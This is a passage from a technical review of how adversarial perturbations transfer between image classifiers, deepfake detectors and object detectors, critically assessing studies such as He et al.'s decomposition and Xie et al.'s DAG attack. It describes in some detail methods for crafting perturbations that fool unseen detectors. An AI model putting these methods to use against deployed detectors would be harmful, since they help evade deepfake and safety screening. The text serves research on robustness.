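Once the two directions are known, an attacker can mix them in other proportions. The original ResNet18 perturbation gives the noise direction about 3.4 times the weight of the noise-reduced direction, which He and colleagues consider too much weight on the peculiarities of one network. They tried other ratios, then moved every pixel value by the full permitted amount so that all the perturbations were the same size.

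| Weight of noise-reduced direction to noise direction | Attacked ResNet18 | Unseen copies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-reduced only | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| 2 : 1 | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| 1.5 : 1 | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| 1 : 1 | 69.8% | 56.4% |
| Original perturbation | 69.8% | 51.0% |

An equal mixture transferred 5 points better than the original and lost nothing on the attacked network. A 2 : 1 mixture gained 14 points on unseen copies but lost 1.3 on the attacked network. This supports the view that the original attack fits its surrogate more closely than it needs to. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, including several of the same authors, add in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that adversarial examples typically overfit the surrogate's architecture as well.

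The mixture has an unfair advantage over the original as an attack, though, because its noise-reduced direction comes from nine additional networks. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary attack on all ten networks at once. The unseen targets were also all ResNet18s, so the experiment doesn't show that reweighting helps a perturbation transfer to a different architecture.

### Architecture bias without an attack

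In the decomposition, architecture bias is what remains after two subtractions, but researchers can also measure it directly, without attacking a model. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made sets of small grey images in which one faint pattern, hidden in random noise, indicated the class. The pattern was positive in one class and negative in the other, so a linear classifier could separate them. The sets differed only in the pattern, which ranged from broad waves to fine ripples.

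Most of the convolutional networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images whatever the pattern. On new images they did well with only some patterns, and these differed between designs. DenseNet-121 generalised to only a few, and plain logistic regression did better. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, which shrink the feature map by merging neighbouring values, performance became much more even across patterns. Pooling could favour some patterns because averaging each two-by-two block of values turns a fine checkerboard of +1 and −1 into zeros but leaves a broad wave nearly unchanged.

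They then ranked all directions in image space by how readily each design separates data along them. They call these the neural anisotropy directions, and estimate them as the eigenvectors of

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\, \nabla_x f_\theta(x)^\top\big]$$

where f is the output of an untrained network with random weights θ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction to which random networks of that design are most sensitive on average. The formula averages over initialisations and involves no training data, so it leaves only the influence of the architecture.

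These directions also affect what a network learns from real photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues hid a signal that revealed the label in every CIFAR-10 training image, along a chosen direction. When that direction ranked high for a ResNet-18, the network relied on the signal and did badly on normal test images, but when it ranked near the bottom, the network mostly ignored the signal and classified those images well.

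ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which He and colleagues also used, have clearly different top directions. Attacks follow the loss gradient, so perturbations from the two designs would differ systematically if training preserved the preferences for these directions. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes a hypothesis by Movahedi and colleagues that these preferences roughly persist through training. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't measure transfer, so the connection between these preferences and the architecture part is an inference. Measuring how much of each architecture part lies along its design's top directions could test it.

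### Are three sources enough?

He et al. consider it clear that only architecture, data and random initialisation could contribute to an adversarial example. Their experiments used the same training method throughout, so they couldn't have detected whether it also contributes.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, did vary the training method. They measured transfer in both directions between pairs of ImageNet classifiers, with changes of up to 8 per pixel value, and used the logarithm of the average success rate as a similarity score. Converted back to percentages, their average scores correspond to these success rates:

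| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 69% | 67% |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime | 26% | 31% |

Changing the training regime, such as the data augmentation or whether the network learns from labels, reduced transfer far more than changing the initialisation did, even though the architecture stayed the same. Architecture mattered even more, with transfer of about 15% across 69 different architectures. The last row mixes several causes, because networks with different regimes also had different initialisations and settings. Even so, the training regime is important enough to include in the list.

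Training also affects how much a perturbation depends on random initialisation. Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. With perturbations limited to 3 per pixel value, the share of successful examples that were specific to one network fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. Awad and colleagues also changed the training objective while keeping the architectures the same, and their adversarially trained surrogates transferred differently.

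Pretraining is harder to classify as architecture, data or random initialisation. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* treats it as a separate factor and finds more transfer between models that share it, but each configuration was trained only once, so the effect of random initialisation was not tested. Hwang and colleagues compared 13 design choices and found that the basic type of network had the largest influence on similarity between models, while input resolution and the design of the first layer mattered about as much as the activation function or the type of normalisation. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, even fell into the same cluster as Swin-T, a transformer. Both have a first layer that cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

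The list of architecture, data and random initialisation is complete only if its categories are very broad, with pretraining counted as data, input size counted as architecture, and the training objective also placed under one of the three. "Architecture" would then cover more than what He and colleagues varied when they swapped a ResNet18 for a DenseNet121.

A deeper difficulty is that the sources can act together. In the two-pixel experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the quadratic model's weakness requires both the pixels added to the data and a design that can multiply them. The weakness can't be divided into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height. The decomposition would assign all of the weakness to architecture because the perturbation fails on the other design, even though changing the data would also remove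 it.

### Right angles by construction

The method also assumes that the three parts are perpendicular to one another. He et al. correctly argue that unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but it is an open question whether these parts are unrelated. The subtraction can't be used to test this, because removing a projection always leaves a remainder perpendicular to it.

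They therefore varied how much of the projection they removed, using Δx − αP instead of Δx − P. Setting α = 0 leaves the original perturbation, and α = 1 gives the method described above. If the true noise part is perpendicular to the rest, the gap between success on the attacked network and success on the nine copies should be largest at α = 1.

| α | Gap in points | Attacked ResNet18 | Nine copies |
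|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.3 | 63.4% | 29.1% |
| 0.8 | 38.3 | 59.7% | 21.4% |
| 1.0 | 36.1 | 52.7% | 16.6% |
| 1.2 | 40.6 | 51.9% | 11.3% |
| 1.5 | 33.5 | 42.9% | 9.4% |

The gap peaked at an α of 1.2, and He and colleagues conclude that their method may only approximate the true components. The data can't support even this tentative conclusion, because the peak could easily be chance variation between runs. The main experiment, with an α of 1 and apparently the same settings, gave 60.2% and 19.8%, a gap of 40.4 points. That is 4.3 points more than the gap at the same α in this table, and almost the same as the gap at 1.2.

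A peak slightly above 1 wouldn't disprove the assumption either. In the three-pixel example, an α of 1.2 gives (−0.4, −0.4, 1). The first two pixels move in the opposite direction from the noise-reduced perturbation. This pushes the retrained copies towards the right answer, so the vector can transfer less than the noise part. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, which fooled one ResNet-18 but left ten others unaffected, come from a similar trade-off.

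The derivation also approximates an attack on the average of several networks as the average of separate attacks. The two can differ because I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient. If three networks have gradients of 3, −1 and −1 at one pixel value, the average gradient is positive, so the joint attack raises that value. Separate attacks would raise it once and lower it twice, so their average lowers it.

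### How much of the data part comes from the data

He et al. trained every network on the same CIFAR-10 images. They varied the random initial weights to find the noise part and the network design to find the architecture part, but they never varied the data. The data part is what several architectures have in common, and these networks shared other things besides training data.

This makes one result partly circular. He and colleagues report that the data part transfers about equally well to all architectures, with fooling ratios of 55% to 60% on unseen copies of the source architecture and 56% to 64% on the others, but they made the data part by attacking those other architectures. The results on unseen copies do show that it isn't tied to particular random weights. To show that it transfers to architectures in general, they would have needed to test it on a fifth architecture that wasn't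 used to make it.

The choice of architectures also affects what is attributed to data. All four networks were convolutional, so a weakness common to convolutional networks but absent from transformers would have been attributed to the data part. Including a few transformers in the average would have moved some of it to the architecture part, even with the same images and perturbation. He et al. assume that the biases of different architectures cancel out on average, which is hard to defend for four networks of the same general kind.

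The next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is better evidence for the role of data than the decomposition is. It showed that perturbations contain patterns that also help classify real photographs, which doesn't follow from transfer alone. One could test the data part itself by training the same architectures on two separate sets of images, as Szegedy and colleagues did with handwritten digits, and checking whether the data part loses its effect on a target trained on the other set.

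Caution is also needed with the figures, because the sizes of the parts might be quite different for fully trained networks and stronger attacks. He and colleagues trained each network for only ten passes through the data because of limited computing power, whereas Crawford and colleagues used 200. The attacks used by He and colleagues were also weak. Even with 100 steps, perturbations made on ResNet18 fooled that same network only 72.9% of the time, while a 100-step attack with a slightly lower perturbation limit reduced the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' ResNet-50 to 3.7%.

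### Two detectors with the same data and different designs

Suppose someone trains a Faster R-CNN and a DETR on the same photographs, each starting from its own random weights. Under the bias-based account, the data part of a perturbation made on one detector should carry over to the other, while the noise and architecture parts should have little effect. Transfer should therefore be well above zero but weaker than between two retrained copies of either detector. Averaging over retrained copies of the surrogate would remove the noise part but not the architecture part.

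Under this account, the drop in transfer to other architectures can vary between surrogates. Noise-reduced perturbations from GoogLeNet fooled unseen copies of GoogLeNet 65.7% of the time and other architectures 41.9% of the time, while those from SENet18 had rates of 53.2% and 49.0%. A surrogate whose perturbations have a large architecture-specific part should transfer badly to other architectures, even if perturbations from those architectures fool it easily. Transfer between two detectors can therefore be stronger in one direction than the other.

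Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that transfer between ImageNet classifiers can be very asymmetric. Iterative attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while attacks in the other direction succeeded on 15.9%. Between VGG-13 and VGG-16, the rates were about 91% both ways. A large architecture part in VGG perturbations would produce this pattern. It would also explain the gap in *AdvSerial* between a DETR variant and YOLO detectors, if YOLO's perturbations had the larger architecture part. But this kind of explanation can fit any asymmetry after the fact. Testing it would require measuring the parts first and using their sizes to predict the transfer rates.

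Results from a task closer to detection suggest that data can account for only a small part of transfer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare two aerial or satellite images of a place and label what has changed. PGD attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the model they were made for, but 4.43% on average on models of other designs. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two models with the same type of encoder, the part that corresponds to a detector's backbone. In the reverse direction, the rate was 12.76%. These rates are far lower than those between the CIFAR-10 classifiers of He and colleagues, which suggests that design plays a large role, though the study didn't measure whether the models' gradients or features were similar.

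Real detectors complicate the prediction, because many start from a pretrained backbone. Ten "retrained" Faster R-CNNs may all begin with the same downloaded ResNet-50 weights. Their random initialisation then differs only in the head, and averaging over them won't remove quirks from the backbone's original training run. Those quirks would remain in the noise-reduced perturbation, and the method would wrongly attribute them to architecture or data. A DETR that started from the same weights could share them too. The two detectors' backbones would then have the effects of architecture, data and random initialisation in common, and perturbations could transfer between them much better than their designs alone would suggest.

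## Controlled tests of architecture against training data

A controlled test changes one property of the models and keeps the others fixed, so that a drop in transfer can be traced to that property.

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) tests both factors on a few networks that detect whether a photograph has been resized or smoothed with a median filter. Barni and colleagues trained one architecture on photographs from three cameras and again on photographs from phones and tablets. On the resizing task, with changes of about 2.5 per pixel value, I-FGSM examples transferred from the camera-trained network to the phone-trained one 69.2% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time in reverse. Sharing an architecture therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, and a difference in training data alone can make transfer one-sided.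 When they kept the data and changed the architecture, the same attack transferred 82.5% of the time for median filtering but rarely for resizing. They tested too few pairs to establish whether architecture or training data matters more.

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sorts attacks into eight cases, according to whether the attacker's and target's models match in data source, architecture and class balance. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of these cases to networks that recognise manipulated faces. The cases are too coarse to explain transfer, because "different architecture" covers both a swap between two convolutional networks and a swap to a transformer, and the cases don't account for pretraining.

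### Sixty deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira use 60 models to isolate the factors more finely. Deepfake detectors classify whole images and don't locate anything, so the results are relevant to an object detector's backbone and training but not to its head.

Three of the six backbones are convolutional (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Pretraining was on either ImageNet or face recognition. Four of the five training sets contain one kind of fake each (swapped, reenacted, wholly synthetic or edited faces), and the fifth contains all four. For every model, Mamede and colleagues altered the same 2,000 fake images, changing each pixel value by at most 8, so that the model would accept them as real. They then tested the altered images on the other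 59 models, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of models per attack. The success rate counts only fakes that the target model had detected before they were altered.

A raw average over these pairs would be misleading. Each detector has nine others with its own backbone and 50 with a different one. Only one of the nine shares its training set, compared with ten of the 50, so the same-backbone pairs start at a disadvantage. Mamede and colleagues therefore compare pairs only within matched groups. One group might contain every pair whose surrogate had ImageNet pretraining and learned from swapped faces, and whose target had face-recognition pretraining and learned from edited faces. The six backbones give 36 such pairs, of which six share a backbone. If those six had an average success rate of 20% and the other 30 had 5%, the group's difference would be 15 points. The reported gain is the plain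 average over all groups h in the set H:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\Big(\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_h^{\,\mathrm{same}} - \overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_h^{\,\mathrm{different}}\Big)$$

Every detector appears in 118 of the 3,540 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. To account for this in their error margins, Mamede and colleagues removed one detector at a time and recomputed everything.

### The gain from each shared property

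They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW–EOT. AutoAttack is a standard suite, and their version combines PGD with a self-adjusting step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the classification, and a gradient-free random search. CW–EOT minimises a Carlini–Wagner-style loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise (the expectation over transformation described earlier). The table gives the gain in success rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The family row covers only pairs with different backbones, and the training-data row leaves out detectors trained on all four kinds of fake.

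| Property that surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |

Every shared property increased transfer under both attacks, but the ranking of their effects differed. An identical backbone had more than twice the effect of any other shared property under AutoAttack. Shared pretraining and shared training data had the largest effects under CW–EOT, but their intervals overlap too much to rank one above the other. Leaving out any one backbone or training set did not change this pattern.

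CW–EOT had a higher average transfer rate than AutoAttack (19.52% compared with 7.21%), but its gain from a shared backbone was almost 9 points lower. Its greater overall strength therefore doesn't explain the reordering, because a stronger attack might be expected to increase all four gains.

Overlap in training data is also not enough to make adversarial examples transfer well. Under CW–EOT, examples transferred between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and those trained on swapped, reenacted or synthetic faces at average rates of 24% to 34%. Between the detectors trained on all four kinds and those trained on edited faces, the rates were only 13% to 14%, although the combined set also contains edited faces. The edited-face detectors recognised edited faces almost perfectly, so they may have relied on an easy cue that the broader detectors relied on less.

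### Do varied inputs shift an attack from design to data?

Random transformations may remove weaknesses specific to an architecture and leave those that come from the data. ViT-B/16 cuts its input into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a 3% shift moves a 224-pixel image by almost 7 pixels, so a perturbation that depends on alignment with the patches could lose its effect. In terms of the bias-based account, the architecture-dependent component would shrink relative to the data-dependent one.

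The estimated effect of sharing an architecture family rose by 3.39 points under CW–EOT, although the interval for the change (−0.34 to 7.11) includes zero. If the transformations removed design-specific weaknesses in general, this effect should have fallen too. At most, they seem to have removed weaknesses specific to an exact backbone.

The attacks also differ in more than their inputs. CW–EOT minimises

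$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\max\{m(T(x+\delta))+\kappa,\ 0\}\big]$$

where T is a random transformation, δ is the perturbation, and m is the surrogate's log-odds for "fake", measured from its decision threshold. Mamede and colleagues set the margin κ to 1. For a threshold of 50%, this means that the attack keeps pushing until the surrogate gives the fake a probability of about 27%. AutoAttack has a different loss and demands no margin, so an image can count as a success when it is barely over the line.

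A margin can have a large effect on its own. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, attacked detectors of median filtering and varied only the margin. The transfer rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from a VGG network to a much shallower one was 8.4% with no margin and 91.2% with the largest. Input diversity, run for comparison, reached 86.8% with changes about twice as large. Increasing the margin also raised the typical change from about 0.09 to 1.0 per pixel value. Mamede and colleagues capped both of their attacks at the same size of change, so the margin may have mattered less there.

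Their study therefore can't show whether varied inputs caused the shift. A direct test would use the same loss with and without input transformations, at margins of 0 and 1. If the transformations caused the shift, adding them should reduce the backbone gain at both margins.

### What a shared backbone or shared pretraining includes

The study trained each configuration once, so it can't separate the effect of random initialisation from the other factors. This also makes "same backbone" ambiguous, because it can mean shared weights or only a shared design. Two detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining start from identical weights. By the study's design, this applies to 40 of the 90 matched groups behind the backbone figure. In the other 50, the pretraining differs and only the design is shared. The published gain of 22.34 points averages over both kinds of group, so part of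 it may come from shared initial weights rather than architecture.

In the pretraining figure, by contrast, 750 of the 870 groups pair detectors with different backbones, which can't have any starting weights in common. Even if the other 120 groups had each gained the maximum of 100 points, the 750 would still need an average gain of almost 9 points to produce the overall average of 21.25 under CW–EOT. So pretraining on the same images and task can make a ResNet and a transformer more alike. Some of the gain may come from details that changed along with the pretraining, such as the optimiser and pixel normalisation.

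Adversarial examples can transfer at very high rates between models that start from the same weights. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) trained independent copies of several classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used the best of three attacks for each pair. For two ordinary ResNets, adversarial examples transferred between copies 71% and 79% of the time. For two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks pretrained on a much larger dataset, the rates were 99% and 100%. Vision transformers with the same kind of pretraining had rates of 94% to 99%. The copies of each pretrained model probably started from the same downloaded weights.

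Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied inherited weights on a larger scale in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets that shared a backbone. Transfer suffered most when the surrogate and target had been adapted differently, meaning that training had updated all the weights in one but only new final layers in the other. A mismatch in the dataset had the second-largest effect, and the number of final layers hardly mattered.

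They also attacked the bare backbone B, with no classifier on top, by using PGD to maximise

$$1 - \cos\big(B(x),\, B(x+\delta)\big)$$

The method pushes the image's features away from their original direction without reference to any class. It needs no knowledge of the target's task, yet it outperformed attacks built on almost all surrogates fine-tuned with partial knowledge of the target. In a test on ResNet-50s, having the backbone's weights was on average at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. The method could in principle be applied to an object detector, since it doesn't use the head.

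Fine-tuning all of a surrogate's weights considerably weakened its attacks. Mamede and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in every detector, yet pretraining remained one of the two largest effects under CW–EOT. These findings are compatible because full fine-tuning can lower the overall success rate while attacks still transfer better between detectors with a common origin than between other pairs.

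### The average surrogate and the best of many

Mamede and colleagues also calculated a best-of-many rate, which counts an image as a success if a version made on any eligible surrogate fools the target. With all 59 other detectors eligible and both attacks available, the mean was 96.37%. The much lower average transfer rates of 7.21% and 19.52% suggest that these detectors are fairly safe from an attacker who picks one surrogate blindly.

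They then excluded every surrogate that shared the target's backbone or was trained on all of the target's fakes. The rate was still 64.48%. Nearly all of it came from CW–EOT, which reached 62.59% alone, compared with 29.71% for AutoAttack.

Unlike the averages, these figures measure how often at least one attempt succeeds. After the exclusions, a detector trained on one kind of fake is still tested with 30 surrogates and two attacks, or 60 attempts per image. Suppose that each of 30 surrogates fools a target on 3% of images. The best-of-30 rate is also 3% if they all succeed on the same images, but about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰) if their successes are independent. A high best-of-many rate can therefore come from many weak surrogates that succeed on different images, even if none of them transfers well on its own.

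An attacker would also need to find out which attempt worked, and a pure transfer attack doesn't provide that feedback. Mamede and colleagues therefore describe the figures as upper bounds. Half of the remaining surrogates still share the target's pretraining, the property with the largest estimated gain under CW–EOT, so they are more similar to the target than the exclusions suggest. Excluding those as well would show how much of the 64.48% remains when the detectors have no obvious common origin.

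The gap also appears beyond deepfakes. *NAT* (2025) uses VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, to train a network that generates perturbations, and tests them on 41 ImageNet models. How well VGG-16 works as a surrogate for transformers depends on how many attempts are allowed. Against seven transformers, the average success rate was 25.0% with one attempt per image, 44.9% with ten and 53.5% with 40.

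### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

In the deepfake study, transfer rates were only 4 to 7 points higher when the surrogate and target belonged to the same broad family. Earlier work on ordinary classifiers had suggested a much larger gap between families. The table shows ImageNet results from Mahmood and colleagues for attacks that changed each pixel value by up to about 16. Each surrogate is a smaller relative of one of the targets, and each rate is again the best of three attacks.

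| Surrogate | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-152 | Large BiT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 40.1% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 86.7% | 24.4% |
| Small BiT model | 8.4% | 18.7% | 24.9% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transfer is generally low between the three groups and high within them, with exceptions such as the two BiT models. The table does not isolate the effect of convolution, because transfer was also weak between ResNets and BiT models, which are both convolutional, perhaps because their pretraining differed. Input size also had a large effect, and changing it reduced transfer more than changing depth did. Examples from a ViT-L/16 that takes 224 by 224 pixel images fooled the smaller ViT-B/16 at the same input size 90.9% of the time, but fooled a ViT-L/16 that takes 512 by 512 pixel images only 64.5% of the time.

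The rates also differed by direction, at 44.0% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 23.8% in reverse. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same asymmetry with FGSM and links it to transformers' weaker reliance on fine, high-frequency patterns. Mamede and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two directions after balancing pretraining and training data across the families. Under CW–EOT, the estimated advantage for transformer surrogates was 0.89 points, with an interval from −7.32 to 9.10. That interval is wide enough to include a moderate asymmetry, and an average over 900 pairs of detectors can also conceal large differences that cancel out. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the transformer architecture alone makes a detector a better surrogate.

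More recent experiments by Awad and colleagues show that transfer between architectures depends on how the surrogate was trained. Adversarial examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet-201 from 74.8% to 8.5%, but cut that of ViT-B/16 only from 83.8% to 53.1%. When the same DenseNet-121 was adversarially trained, its examples cut ViT-B/16's accuracy to 34.6%. Examples from an ordinary ViT-Tiny, which belongs to the target's own family, cut it to 33.9%, so adversarial training made up for almost all of the difference in architecture.

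The gap between convolutional and transformer targets also depends on the attack. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where a ResNet-50 is the surrogate, two of the strongest attacks perform almost equally well against three convolutional targets. P2FA, which disrupts the surrogate's most important internal features, averages 93.2%, and MEF, which looks for perturbations whose close neighbours also raise the loss, averages 93.6%. Against four transformers, P2FA averages 69.5% and MEF averages 81.6%. On the plain ViT alone, P2FA reaches 43.7% and MEF reaches 68.4%, a difference of about 25 points.

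## Pixel perturbations carried from one detector to another

The controlled tests on classifiers leave out the detection head, so its effect has to be measured on object detectors. Xie, Wang and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic transfer test on such networks in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). Their perturbations transferred far better between detectors with the same backbone than between those with different backbones. Tests on newer detectors mostly show the same pattern, with some large exceptions.

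### An attack on every proposal

The attack is called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), and it treats detection as a long list of classifications, one for each proposed box. For each proposal tₙ with correct class lₙ, DAG picks a wrong class l′ₙ at random, and then lowers the loss

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\big]$$

Here X is the image and f is the detector's raw score for a class. A proposal that scores 9 for "dog" and 2 for the chosen wrong class, "train", adds 7 to the sum. At each step, DAG computes the gradient only for proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. It scales this gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, then adds the scaled gradient to the image. It stops when the detector no longer classifies any proposal correctly, or after 150 steps.

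Changing the image changes which boxes the detector proposes, so the detector may still find the object through a new box. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues raised the overlap limit in non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90 during the attack. This increased the number of proposals per image from about 300 to 3,000, so the attack targeted a box close to nearly every likely one.

DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of its perturbations, but they are very small because it stops as soon as the detector misclassifies every targeted proposal. The typical colour change per pixel was 0.4 to 0.7 on the 0 to 255 scale, with red, green and blue combined.

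Xie and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with two backbones, ZFNet and the deeper VGG-16. They used one version of each trained on the 2007 photographs of PASCAL VOC, a public dataset with 20 object classes, and another trained on the 2007 and 2012 photographs together. R-FCN, another two-stage detector, served only as a target. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Perturbation made on | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, both years | VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, both years | R-FCN, ResNet-50 |
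|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 |
| ZFNet, both years | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 |
| VGG-16, both years | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 |

Perturbations transferred between detectors with the same backbone lowered the target's accuracy by 24 to 46 points. Between ZFNet and VGG-16, the drop was 2 to 5 points, even when both detectors had the same kind of head and were trained on the same photographs. Overlap in the training photographs can't explain the strong transfer within a backbone, because when Xie and colleagues trained two ZFNet detectors on sets with no photograph in common, perturbations still lowered accuracy by 31 points in one direction and 28 in the other.

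This counts against the idea that shared training data is enough for transfer, and is consistent with a large architecture-dependent component. But some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from inherited ImageNet weights. The small size of the perturbations also matters, because DAG barely pushes the image over the surrogate's decision boundary, and any gap between the two detectors' boundaries can then be enough to stop the transfer.

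### Shuffling and adding perturbations

Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation to check that its magnitude alone does no harm. Shuffling keeps the same values but moves them. The shuffled perturbations lowered the mAP of the four Faster R-CNN detectors by less than half a point, so the damage from the original perturbations depends on how their values are arranged. But shuffling also moves changes away from the objects, so this control doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of its position.

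Perturbations hardly affected detectors with another backbone, so Xie and colleagues inferred that different network structures produce roughly "orthogonal" perturbations. They called two networks' perturbations orthogonal if each barely changes the other network's output. They did not report the angle between the perturbations.

Under the alignment formula, a perturbation that barely changes the target's loss is nearly perpendicular to the target's gradient. A small change in mAP is weaker evidence of this, because a perturbation just large enough to fool the detector it was made for might barely change another detector's mAP even if its cosine similarity with that detector's gradient were well above chance.

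If perturbations from different backbones barely interfere with each other, an attacker can add them together. Adding the two perturbations made on the "both years" detectors cut mAP to 2.13 for the ZFNet version and 4.28 for the VGG-16 version, almost as low as each detector's own perturbation did. The sum also transferred better than either perturbation alone to detectors that weren't used to make it. On R-FCN with a ResNet-50, the ZFNet perturbation lowered mAP by 4.1 points and the VGG-16 one by 5.9, while their sum lowered it by 12.5. Shuffled sums again had almost no effect.

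The gain on R-FCN doesn't depend on the perturbations being orthogonal. To first order, adding perturbations together raises any detector's loss by the sum of the rises each causes alone, whatever the angle between them. The sum is also longer than either perturbation alone, by about 41% if the two are perpendicular and equally long. A fairer comparison would be between the sum and one of the perturbations scaled up to the same length.

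### Backbone against head

Xie and colleagues also attacked FCN, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. One version of FCN has the same VGG-16 backbone as one Faster R-CNN model but a different task and head, so they could partly separate the backbone's effect from the head's.

| Made on | Tested on | What they share | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | FCN, VGG-16 | Backbone | 11.8 |
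| FCN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Backbone | 12.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Task and head | 2.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Task and head | 1.9 |

Perturbations transferred better between networks with the same backbone but different tasks than between networks with the same task but different backbones. The FCN score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, so its points aren't quite the same as points of mAP. Another pair of results differs only in the target's backbone. Perturbations from the VGG-16 FCN lowered the score of DeepLab, a second segmentation network, by 25.6 points when DeepLab had a VGG-16 backbone and by 2.1 points when it had a ResNet-101.

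*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* repeats the comparison with newer models, larger perturbations and driving photographs. It attacks each of 11 models with 40 steps of PGD, changing pixel values by up to 16, and tests the resulting images on all the other models. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, and PVT and Swin-T are transformer backbones. The table gives mAP.

| Target | No attack | Made on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Made on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 |
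|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 |

Switching between a two-stage and a one-stage head had almost no effect on transfer as long as both detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone. Even switching to a deeper backbone of the same type reduced transfer more than changing the head did. This is expected from the chain rule for detectors if the two heads rely on similar backbone features.

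The surrogate's head still affects transfer. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet did more damage than those from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN on all nine of the other models, even the other Faster R-CNNs. RetinaNet's training loss covers every anchor in the image, while Faster R-CNN computes its loss on a sample, so an attack on RetinaNet may disturb the feature map more thoroughly. The study didn't test this explanation.

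A shared backbone also helped much less between one of the Faster R-CNNs and Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a transformer decoder, which both used Swin-T. Perturbations from that Faster R-CNN lowered Mask2Former's score by 13.9 points, compared with 9 to 10 for segmentation models with ResNet backbones. In the other direction, Mask2Former's perturbations lowered the Swin-T Faster R-CNN's score by 9.4 points and the other detectors' scores by about 5. The shared backbone added only about 4 points in each direction, so either Swin-T passes on less of a perturbation than a ResNet does, or Mask2Former's head uses the backbone's features very differently.

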